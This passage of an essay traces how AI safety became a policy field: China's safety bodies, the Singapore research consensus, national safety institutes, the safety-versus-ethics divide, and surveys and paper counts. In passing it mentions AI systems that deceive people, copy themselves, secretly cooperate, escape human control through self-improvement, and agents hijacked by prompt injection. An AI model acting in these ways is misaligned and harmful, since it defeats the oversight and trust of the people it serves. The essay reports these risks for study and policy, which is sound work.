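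It is also unclear whether Xi means the same thing by "control" as the scientists do. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before his speech, leaned towards a broad idea of preserving human judgement and power. A large state-linked think tank had acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The AAAI panel had reasoned similarly in 2009.

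Comparing dates has another weakness, which is that some of the same people worked on both kinds of text. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 ethical norms and later signed several of the dialogues' statements. He already believed that people should control AI before the meeting in Oxford. The dialogues probably had less effect on official vocabulary than on scientists like him, who gained foreign allies, more detailed proposals and a new reason for officials to listen to them.

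### Safety at the World AI Conference

Shanghai's World AI Conference is China's main AI event, with robots and company stands in one building and political speeches in another. It has much more authority than the dialogues because companies watch it for signs of what the government wants. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang became the most senior official yet to attend. He returned in 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026.

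Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, held a forum on the most advanced AI systems at the conference in July 2024. Bengio, Zhang and Zeng spoke, as did Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao told the conference that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

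Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100. Although the subject's share of the programme hardly changed, in 2025 the conference devoted one of its most important sessions to safety for the first time. At that session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government-affiliated think tank, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear technology. Yu's institution evaluates AI models and helps write Chinese standards, so its concern has more practical influence than a visiting professor's.

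Zheng Nanning, a former university president, gave an even more surprising speech, as he had not previously discussed the dangers of frontier AI in public. He warned that an AI system in charge of its own training might develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. If he said anything similar there, China's leaders heard the idea from someone who had not signed the dialogues' statements.

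Concordia AI organizes safety forums and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, so it has reason to look for signs of progress, but it also noted that the conference's action plan named no government body to carry out its proposals. The plan called for risk assessments, shared testing platforms and a way for countries to exchange information about threats. Concordia's summary of the plan's safety provisions includes no red lines, although the scientists had called for them in the same city a day earlier.

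The conference has also led to new institutions. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) announced a centre for AI governance that would help other countries build expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report on tests of 18 leading models against it. The framework covers familiar dangers such as biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves or deceive people. Chinese researchers were already publishing nearly 15 papers a month on these subjects in the six months to May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

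### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, some of China's leading AI experts wanted one too. Singer and colleagues describe how they got it, drawing on interviews with dozens of people and hundreds of Chinese documents.

In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. A month later, a Communist Party plenum listed the supervision of AI safety among its goals, next to pandemics and cybersecurity. It did not specify the risks, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership was interested. Several groups began competing to become the Chinese institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Shanghai and Beijing each founded a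 local laboratory for AI safety and governance that year.

China also had to consider how founding an AI safety institute would look. It wanted to lead on AI governance, and ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* observed that people sometimes saw the institutes as an "Anglo invention". Even Japan's institute has an English name, which its staff write in Japanese phonetic characters. If China founded an institute on the Western model, it could not be sure that the other institutes would let it join their network.

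The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It connects existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between them. Its founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This wording was more explicit than anything in the summit's own statement.

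But Singer and colleagues could find no separate budget, staff or research teams at the association. Britain's institute then had about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The Chinese body's website existed only in English, and its main job was to represent China abroad. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name, but after it in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects what each audience wanted to hear.

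They conclude that the presence of prominent Chinese people at Bletchley, and among the signatories of the extinction statement, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth. The new body's founders presented it as China's version of a safety institute, a kind of organization that had not existed before Bletchley, which supports this conclusion. According to the same analysis, however, the government probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. This is pragmatic legitimacy, because officials could see the use of a safety institute whether or not they shared the scientists' fears.

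At the World AI Conference in July 2025, an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed that the association had government support. A year later, the association held a closed-door dialogue at the conference on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)). It may not remain China's main representative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new world organization for AI, based in Shanghai, to take over that role.

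### Singapore as host

Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States, and its government had already tested AI models with the Beijing academy. On 26 April 2025 it brought more than 100 people from 11 countries to a conference on AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists the research problems that came out of the conference.

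A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. They took proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from earlier lists by companies, academics and government institutes, then sent the draft to everyone who was coming. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the committee tried to keep the points most of them agreed on. The committee left out policy, which removed the subjects Chinese and American participants were most likely to disagree about.

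The document divides technical research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm might be. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers deciding what a system should do, building it accordingly, and checking that it does so.
- **Control** means monitoring a system once people are using it and intervening when it goes wrong.

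The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons might count as part of the system's design or as a control placed around it, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

Song and colleagues also tried to explain why competitors should cooperate. Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety because a crash hurts the whole industry and safety knowledge gives neither company much advantage. Similarly, rival AI developers might share methods for assessing risk. The comparison works best for methods that do not also make a model more capable, and it is not always obvious in advance which methods those are.

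The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, together with researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory. One came from the Beijing academy, which the US government had placed under export restrictions. All took part as individuals. The contributor list includes nobody from the American government's institute or China's largest AI companies.

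Contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the following year, at the second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Thirteen countries took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes repairing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The same researchers also published a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

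Singapore was a neutral place to meet, but most of the organizers had already taken a position on AI safety. Five of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Zhang, had signed the Ditchley Park statement, and Xue had signed later ones. The Singapore meetings therefore grew partly out of the scientists' dialogues. The consensus reached in Singapore is good evidence that specialists in rival countries can agree on research problems, but much weaker evidence of what the wider profession in either country thinks is important.

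### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, inside an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Japan took the model and the name from the summit, but it also had another reason to act, because it had led talks among the G7 governments on rules for advanced AI during 2023.

South Korea is the clearest case of a summit leading to an institute. Its government announced one at the summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024 and opened it that November, at a research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. As host, South Korea was asking other governments to support a network of such institutes, so it had good reason to create its own.

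India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, a few weeks before Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit. Like China, India chose to connect existing organizations instead of creating a large new one. Singer and colleagues point out that the Indian announcement did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control. The summits had spread the idea of a safety institute faster than they had spread the fear that led Britain to create the first one.

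The Japanese and South Korean institutes still sent staff to Singapore in May 2026, which is some evidence that they have lasted. India's government contributor that year came from the ministry.

### Different priorities in Africa and Latin America

Many governments in Africa and Latin America had more immediate concerns than losing control of frontier AI, which few companies or universities in their countries could afford to develop. ITU describes the African Union's priorities as control over the continent's own data, trustworthy digital infrastructure and ethical use of AI. By April 2025, the Union had helped 22 member states begin drafting national strategies.

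The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions when it asked for views on AI before its Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most UN members are developing countries, so the governments' answer probably reflects those countries' needs better than the summit declarations do. The ranking does not mean that governments dismissed the dangers, since a health ministry without reliable computers may agree that a rogue AI would be terrible and still want the computers first.

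China has offered to meet these needs. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. DW reported that they included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the offer would appeal to countries that cannot afford American models and dislike following rules they did not write, but she wanted to see more of them join before she was convinced. Russia and Belarus also signed, and joining is a diplomatic choice as well as a technical one, so membership does not show what a country thinks of how Britain had defined safety.

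People in these regions had little opportunity to influence the definition. Only three African governments attended the Bletchley summit. The contributors to the first Singapore Consensus included one person with a Latin American affiliation, at a Franco-Chilean research centre, and nobody from an African institution.

### What each approach left behind

| | Money | Posts | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
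| Scientists' dialogues and China's association | No separate budget found in 2025 | No separate staff found in 2025 | Five joint statements between 2023 and 2026 |
| Singapore's research meetings | No grants programme comparable to the one after Puerto Rico | A secretariat drawn from existing organizations | Research agendas in 2025 and 2026, and a report on agents |
| Institutes founded around summits | S$10 million a year in Singapore | About 23 early staff in Japan, and at least 30 planned in South Korea | Joint tests of AI models with other institutes |

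Government ministries created the most AI safety jobs. They already had budgets and buildings, and a summit gave them a date to work toward and an example to copy. A young computer scientist in Seoul or Tokyo could then apply for work in AI safety without having to persuade anyone that the subject was serious. But ministries can change the work as easily as they created it, since an institute founded for diplomatic reasons has no particular duty to study loss of control over AI.

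The dialogues cost much less and created almost no new jobs, but they kept the most alarming possibilities under discussion while the summits were dropping them. Several of the people who planned Singapore's conference came from the dialogues. Singapore persuaded employees of competing companies and countries to put their names to one list of problems, and did so again a year later with large Chinese companies present. Bengio and colleagues hope the list will guide research funding, but so far the main result is the list itself.

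## Whose idea of AI safety became respectable?

The eight people who planned the first Singapore conference chose who would help write its list of research problems. Organizers of such events also influence what counts as part of a field and who may speak for it. The British government focused the Bletchley summit on misuse and loss of control, and left discrimination and mass automation to other bodies. Researchers who had spent years studying discrimination by AI systems objected that the summit did not count their work as safety.

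### How scientists draw boundaries

Sociologists call this activity boundary work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities when money or authority depends on it, rather than looking for a single property that sets science apart. He found that they emphasize whichever qualities of science contrast best with a particular rival. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, presented science as factual and useful when competing with the clergy, but as abstract theory when competing with engineers, whose work was already useful. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both useful and theoretical.

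Tyndall was trying to extend the authority of science. Scientists also use boundary work to avoid outside control. In 1982, for example, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that the Soviet military gained very little from basic university research, and that the leaks came mainly from equipment sales, spies and illegal trade. Scientists also use boundary work to exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, as anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh did to phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the skull.

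AI researchers have done much the same. The 2009 panel attributed fear of an intelligence explosion to novelists and futurists. Chris Olah and Michelle Donelan later promised to move beyond speculation. Their promises made AI safety look more scientific by distancing the field from the arguments that had started it.

Critics of the field draw boundaries too. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many researchers consider such work "pseudo scientific and fear mongering". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the reverse insult, that research on present harms is "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

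### A dispute about control and justice

People usually call the two sides AI safety and AI ethics. Suppose a company trains a program to choose job applicants, and the program favors men because the company mostly hired men in the past. A safety researcher would probably say the designers gave the program the wrong goal, because they trained it to imitate old decisions when they wanted good employees. An ethics researcher would also ask why the company had hired so few women, whether it should use such a program at all, and how a rejected applicant could appeal. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

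They also describe each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers say that focusing on improbable future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalized groups. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system.

The complaint that AI safety distracts from problems such as discrimination is more convincing for attention than for money. Open Philanthropy compared AI risk with biosecurity and geomagnetic storms when it chose its priorities in 2015, so without AI safety its money might well have gone to pandemics rather than research on discrimination. At a two-day summit, however, the hours ministers spent on loss of control left less time to discuss hiring software.

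### A small community with money

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) attributes the strong influence of concern about catastrophe to an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community formed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

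The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do some good. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she realizes that the community that shaped her major decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and policymakers.

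The four activities reinforce one another. Forums and career advisers bring in new people, and forecasters attach numbers to events that have never happened, which makes those events easier to discuss with officials. A prize can draw outsiders into working on a problem as the community has defined it. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they keep contributing to the debate.

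Ahmed told Overthink that the community was fairly small when the study began in 2022 but had a lot of money from foundations and technology billionaires. One source was the Future Fund, the grant-maker attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund closed that year when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Ahmed also mentioned polling organizations that measure public fear of AI, and a $20 million pool of grants at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Gieryn had used the NSF as an example of everyday boundary work, because its standards let it fund some physicists but no psychics.

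The study cannot show what share of all AI safety researchers were effective altruists, because its search for people working on AI safety began with the Future Fund, which existed to support effective altruist and longtermist causes. This method was likely to find effective altruists, and could easily have missed an engineer who worked on reliable image recognition and never read the forums.

They also described only one community. Fairness researchers have foundations, student followers and their own conference too, so it is hard to know whether AI safety was unusually close-knit or just better funded. Ahmed herself said that the community was using think tanks, polls and foundations as they were designed to be used. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat, and found "various and contested ambitions" to direct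 research, which suggests less unity than the phrase "epistemic community" does.

The history of the events nevertheless supports much of what Ahmed and colleagues say. Several organizers of the early workshops had ties to MIRI or the Puerto Rico conference, and the same few donors paid for much of the research. The community had also built an intellectual culture outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, this freed it from academia's "baggage" but perhaps also deprived it of some of academia's strengths.

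### How separate are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and the fairness conference FAccT. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

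Each paper's score was the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A paper that scored 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers. Each author also had a score, calculated the same way from all their papers.

The main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. This probably exaggerates how much authors avoid the other camp. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they would tend to have the same label even if neither cared about the other's camp.

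Roytburg and Miller also say that the 83.1 per cent are collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but this does not fit their definitions. A paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. Collaborations across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the researchers presumably assigned to the nearer camp. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed.

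The study also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate two people. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe.

| Pair of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

After five steps, a safety author and an ethics author are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics authors. If the labels were unrelated to who works with whom, 21.5 per cent of cross-camp pairs would be connected at that point. The actual share is lower, so the camps are somewhat separated, but much less than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

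The 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most co-authorship networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, and this one would do so even if the camps had no dispute.

Their safety group also differs greatly from the community Ahmed and colleagues studied, because it includes anyone who published on robustness or explainability at a large conference and leaves out the forums entirely. The results therefore show that conference authors are moderately divided, but give little evidence of how isolated the forum community was.

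### Does AI safety cover less than its name suggests?

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. Some treat the field as mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The first view gives little attention to bias and privacy, while the second excludes philosophical work on why a machine might seek power.

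Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition is better because it explains what the field's varied projects have in common. Much research on robustness or on a model's inner workings applies to small and large harms alike. A chatbot's training data, for example, can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. They also expect the broad definition to prevent more harm, because funders and governments would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. Under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future superintelligence would count as doing safety research.

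They anticipate the objection that work on catastrophes would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it really prevented the most harm. This is fair in principle, but nobody can calculate the harm prevented by research on a machine that does not exist, so reviewers might always prefer projects that address documented harms. If Thaler is right that known categories matter, a very broad definition could also weaken the field's standing, because "everything that prevents harm from AI" hardly counts as a category.

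Their evidence consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, which may differ from what researchers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide a better test by comparing 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from companies, research institutes, universities and an earlier review. One of them sorted all the papers by the risks they address.

The safety papers most often concerned ordinary technical faults, such as poor design choices, systems that work only on their training data, and misleading benchmarks, so the field covers much more than preventing catastrophe. It does not cover every kind of harm, though. Safety researchers hardly touched environmental inequality, the management of workers by algorithm, or the collection of data without consent. Ethics researchers paid almost no attention to AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate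 with each other.

The comparison is biased because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers by field before comparing their contents. A privacy paper presented at an ethics conference counts as ethics, whatever its author would call it. They also read only titles and abstracts. Still, they found both groups working on transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and the wording of the safety papers has grown closer to that of the ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may account for some of this shift.

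The gap between definition and practice was clearest at Bletchley, where the official definition of AI safety was broad but the agenda was narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument fits that summit better than it fits the research literature.

### Did companies define the problem?

Besides complaining about the agenda, some critics of Bletchley suspected that AI companies had helped define the problem that governments would then ask them to solve. They had considerable evidence. People from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI had helped organize the Puerto Rico conference and write *Concrete Problems*, and the heads of the leading companies had met Rishi Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit.

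The chosen dangers also suited the companies fairly well. Misuse is mainly the fault of a terrorist or hacker, and loss of control mostly concerns machines that do not exist yet, so neither draws much attention to what the companies sell now. In Gieryn's terms, this focus protects the companies' autonomy, much as the 1982 panel protected universities by blaming others for the leaks. The favoured remedy, having experts test models that companies lent them voluntarily, did not threaten anyone's business.

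The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization represented at Bletchley, has long argued that the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few companies is one of the main dangers of AI. A model could pass every safety test and still give its owner enormous power over workers, newspapers and governments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly warn that a narrow definition of safety lets developers talk about it while resisting effective regulation.

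Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity" because it marginalized the people most affected by AI. Dario Amodei later used the same phrase about the Paris summit, for nearly the opposite reason.

Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of First Monday. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors extend the charge to research, saying that what people can publish in mainstream computer science appears to depend on "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists".

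The charge can be true without a conspiracy, since an executive who sincerely fears superintelligence and an official who needs technical advice could together produce the same agenda.

The worry about AI is older than the AI companies, which is the usual reply to the claim that they invented the danger to advertise their products. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" would come closer as machines became more capable. Donald Michie asked about a machine take-over in 1972, and MIRI was discussing the problem long before OpenAI existed. This history disproves the claim, but it does not show that the companies had no influence over what governments did about the danger. Some of the companies also grew out of the worry. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI within a year of his gift to safety research,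 and Amodei had assessed safety grants before co-founding Anthropic. Their leaders could therefore be sincere and also have a commercial interest.

Defenders of the summits can also point to a government publication, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which has sections on bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment. Roytburg and Miller say that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, but they are wrong to cite this one as an example. Its outside reviewers included 14 companies and 19 civil society organizations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. But the reviewers included no trade union, and it is much easier for a government to include a harm in a report than to act on it.

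Scientists who do not work for AI companies also lead much of the field. Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao are university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio and Russell also advised on the pause letter, which did not serve the companies' interests. Their independence is good evidence against the charge that companies run the field. That evidence is weaker for technical research, because anyone who wants to study the most advanced models before release needs the developer's permission.

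The later summits provide a rough test of the charge that talk of catastrophe mainly served the companies. If it had, they should have lost influence when governments stopped talking about it. But the New Delhi summit, which left safety out of its declaration, resembled a trade fair, and safety researchers met at side events, so companies evidently do not need an agenda of catastrophe to have influence at a summit.

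It is hard to tell whether Bletchley's narrow agenda left anyone less protected from present harms. To show that it did, critics would need to identify a rule on discrimination or workers' rights that a government dropped because it was busy with frontier AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, with requirements for AI in hiring and policing, so at least one large government addressed both frontier AI and present harms.

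### The Columbia Convening's alternative

The Columbia Convening, the November 2024 meeting that followed Mozilla and Columbia University's letter on openness, produced a different research agenda. Camille François and colleagues describe its aim as letting more people do safety work, which could include people at hospitals and in small research groups.

The participants chose five priorities. They wanted to involve the communities that AI affects in deciding what counts as harm, and to extend the existing lists of harms accordingly. They also wanted better filters for dangerous or abusive content, safety tools that many developers could share, and stronger safeguards for AI agents. They noted that few tests covered languages other than English or systems that combine text with images and sound. Agents also had weak defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in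 a web page or document that the agent will read.

Much of this would have been welcome at Bletchley, and the work on agents overlaps with what government institutes were starting to test. The disagreement is mainly about who should test the models. Britain's institute relies on a small expert staff with privileged access, whereas the Columbia agenda relies on many outsiders with public access. Outsiders may notice harms that officials in London would never think to test for, such as insults in a language none of them speaks. But if outsiders find that an open model can help someone make a weapon, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

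## Did the events change what researchers study?

The Columbia and Singapore agendas list topics that their contributors want others to study, but nobody is obliged to follow them. Conferences, letters and summits could have made safety work acceptable, increased the amount of it, or steered researchers towards particular topics. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a profession can approve of a subject that few of its members study, and many newcomers can work on topics that no conference recommended.

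### Researchers approved before ChatGPT

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the results. Each time, they had asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research relative to how much it ..." They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, with examples ranging from formal verification to policy. In autumn 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also asked a similar group how much to prioritize safety research, but described safety differently.

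| Survey | Number of answers | Response rate | Wanted safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 167 | Somewhat above 15% | 49% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 in the whole survey | 17% | 68% |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 263 | 17% | 68% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 1,329 | 15% | 70% |

The early surveys had so few answers that chance alone could produce a difference of nearly ten points between 2016 and 2022, but it is very unlikely to produce one of 19 points. The two-point difference between 2022 and 2023 is well within the margin of error.

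The increase therefore came before ChatGPT, the open letters of 2023 and the summits, and probably before the end of 2019. *Concrete Problems* and the first safety workshops appeared in the same period, so the timing fits the theory that conferences made the subject acceptable. But there was also bad news about ordinary AI in those years. When Zhang and colleagues asked which problems companies and governments should manage carefully, researchers put biased software in criminal justice and the safety of self-driving vehicles near the top. They gave less weight than the American public did to aligning AI with human values. Concern about these ordinary problems could have led researchers to want more safety research even if they had never heard of the Puerto Rico conference.

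The flat result in 2023 is hard to interpret because the question is about the gap between how much support safety gets and how much researchers think it should get. A researcher who thinks safety gets too little support will answer "more" in both years, even if funding has doubled in between.

About 85 per cent of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. About a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, about two-thirds of the other respondents must have wanted it too. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the surveys, which is a reason to look closely at the method,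 but it seems sound.

Researchers may approve of safety research without choosing to do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how respondents judged Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Andrew Ng took a similar position in 2015, when he endorsed safety research but left it to others.

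More recent surveys give mixed results. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers did not suggest that the profession was fixated on existential danger. But people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who wrote "misinformation" might still have supported work on loss of control. AI Impacts also notes that only 4 per cent of those invited responded.

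For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The 2009 panel had expressed "overall skepticism" about a similar idea. Among those interviewed, academics were still more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth. The 25 were a selected group, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole profession.

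In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 per cent of those Grace and colleagues surveyed preferred slower progress. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but opinion seems to have shifted again, this time after AI agents broke into real organizations.

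### Two per cent or eight?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles across the English-language literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that annual output roughly quadrupled. But AI research as a whole also grew, and safety made up only about 2 per cent of it. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had given the same share for 2017 to 2022, so on this measure safety did not grow as a share of AI research.

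By contrast, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that safety's share of papers accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by subject, based on their titles and abstracts.

Much of the difference comes from how each count defines AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in the real world, which covers bias, explainability and resistance to corrupted data. The conference count includes only work on frontier AI and misalignment, and puts fairness and general reliability into separate classes. A paper on gender bias in hiring software would count as safety research only under ETO's definition. ETO also leaves out research agendas,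 so even the Singapore Consensus would not qualify.

The two counts also cover different sets of papers and different years. ETO's 2 per cent is a share of all AI research, including routine applications in medicine or farming, and its series stops just before the biggest jump at the conferences. The figures are compatible if the older subjects grew at about the same pace as AI research overall while research on advanced models grew much faster.

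People are harder to count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the staff of organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, and a reader replied that dozens were missing. Such a count would also miss a professor who writes one safety paper a year, and these occasional contributors now matter a great deal. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a connection to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some connections, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but that would not change the pattern.

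Open Philanthropy appears as a funder in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Together these are at most 6 per cent of the safety papers since 2019, so direct grants from these donors cannot explain most of the growth, though they may have paid to train some of the people behind it.

Governments have also begun to pay for research outside their own institutes. The US National Science Foundation had a $20 million pool of grants, and in July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million. By then the number of safety papers at the conferences had been growing for two years.

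### What persisted, and what was new

The 2015 priorities document and the Singapore Consensus are a decade apart, and several people helped with both.

| Question | 2015 priorities document | Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system do what people want? | Verification and validity | Development |
| Can people correct or stop it? | Control | Control |
| What dangerous things can it do? | No heading of its own | Risk assessment |
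| How can society withstand misuse? | No heading of its own | Societal resilience, added in 2026 |

The first two questions have hardly changed, probably because they would make sense for almost any automatic system. The other two became urgent because of what AI systems could do. There was little point in testing whether the AI of 2015 could help with biological weapons, and the Singapore contributors added resilience after misuse had grown.

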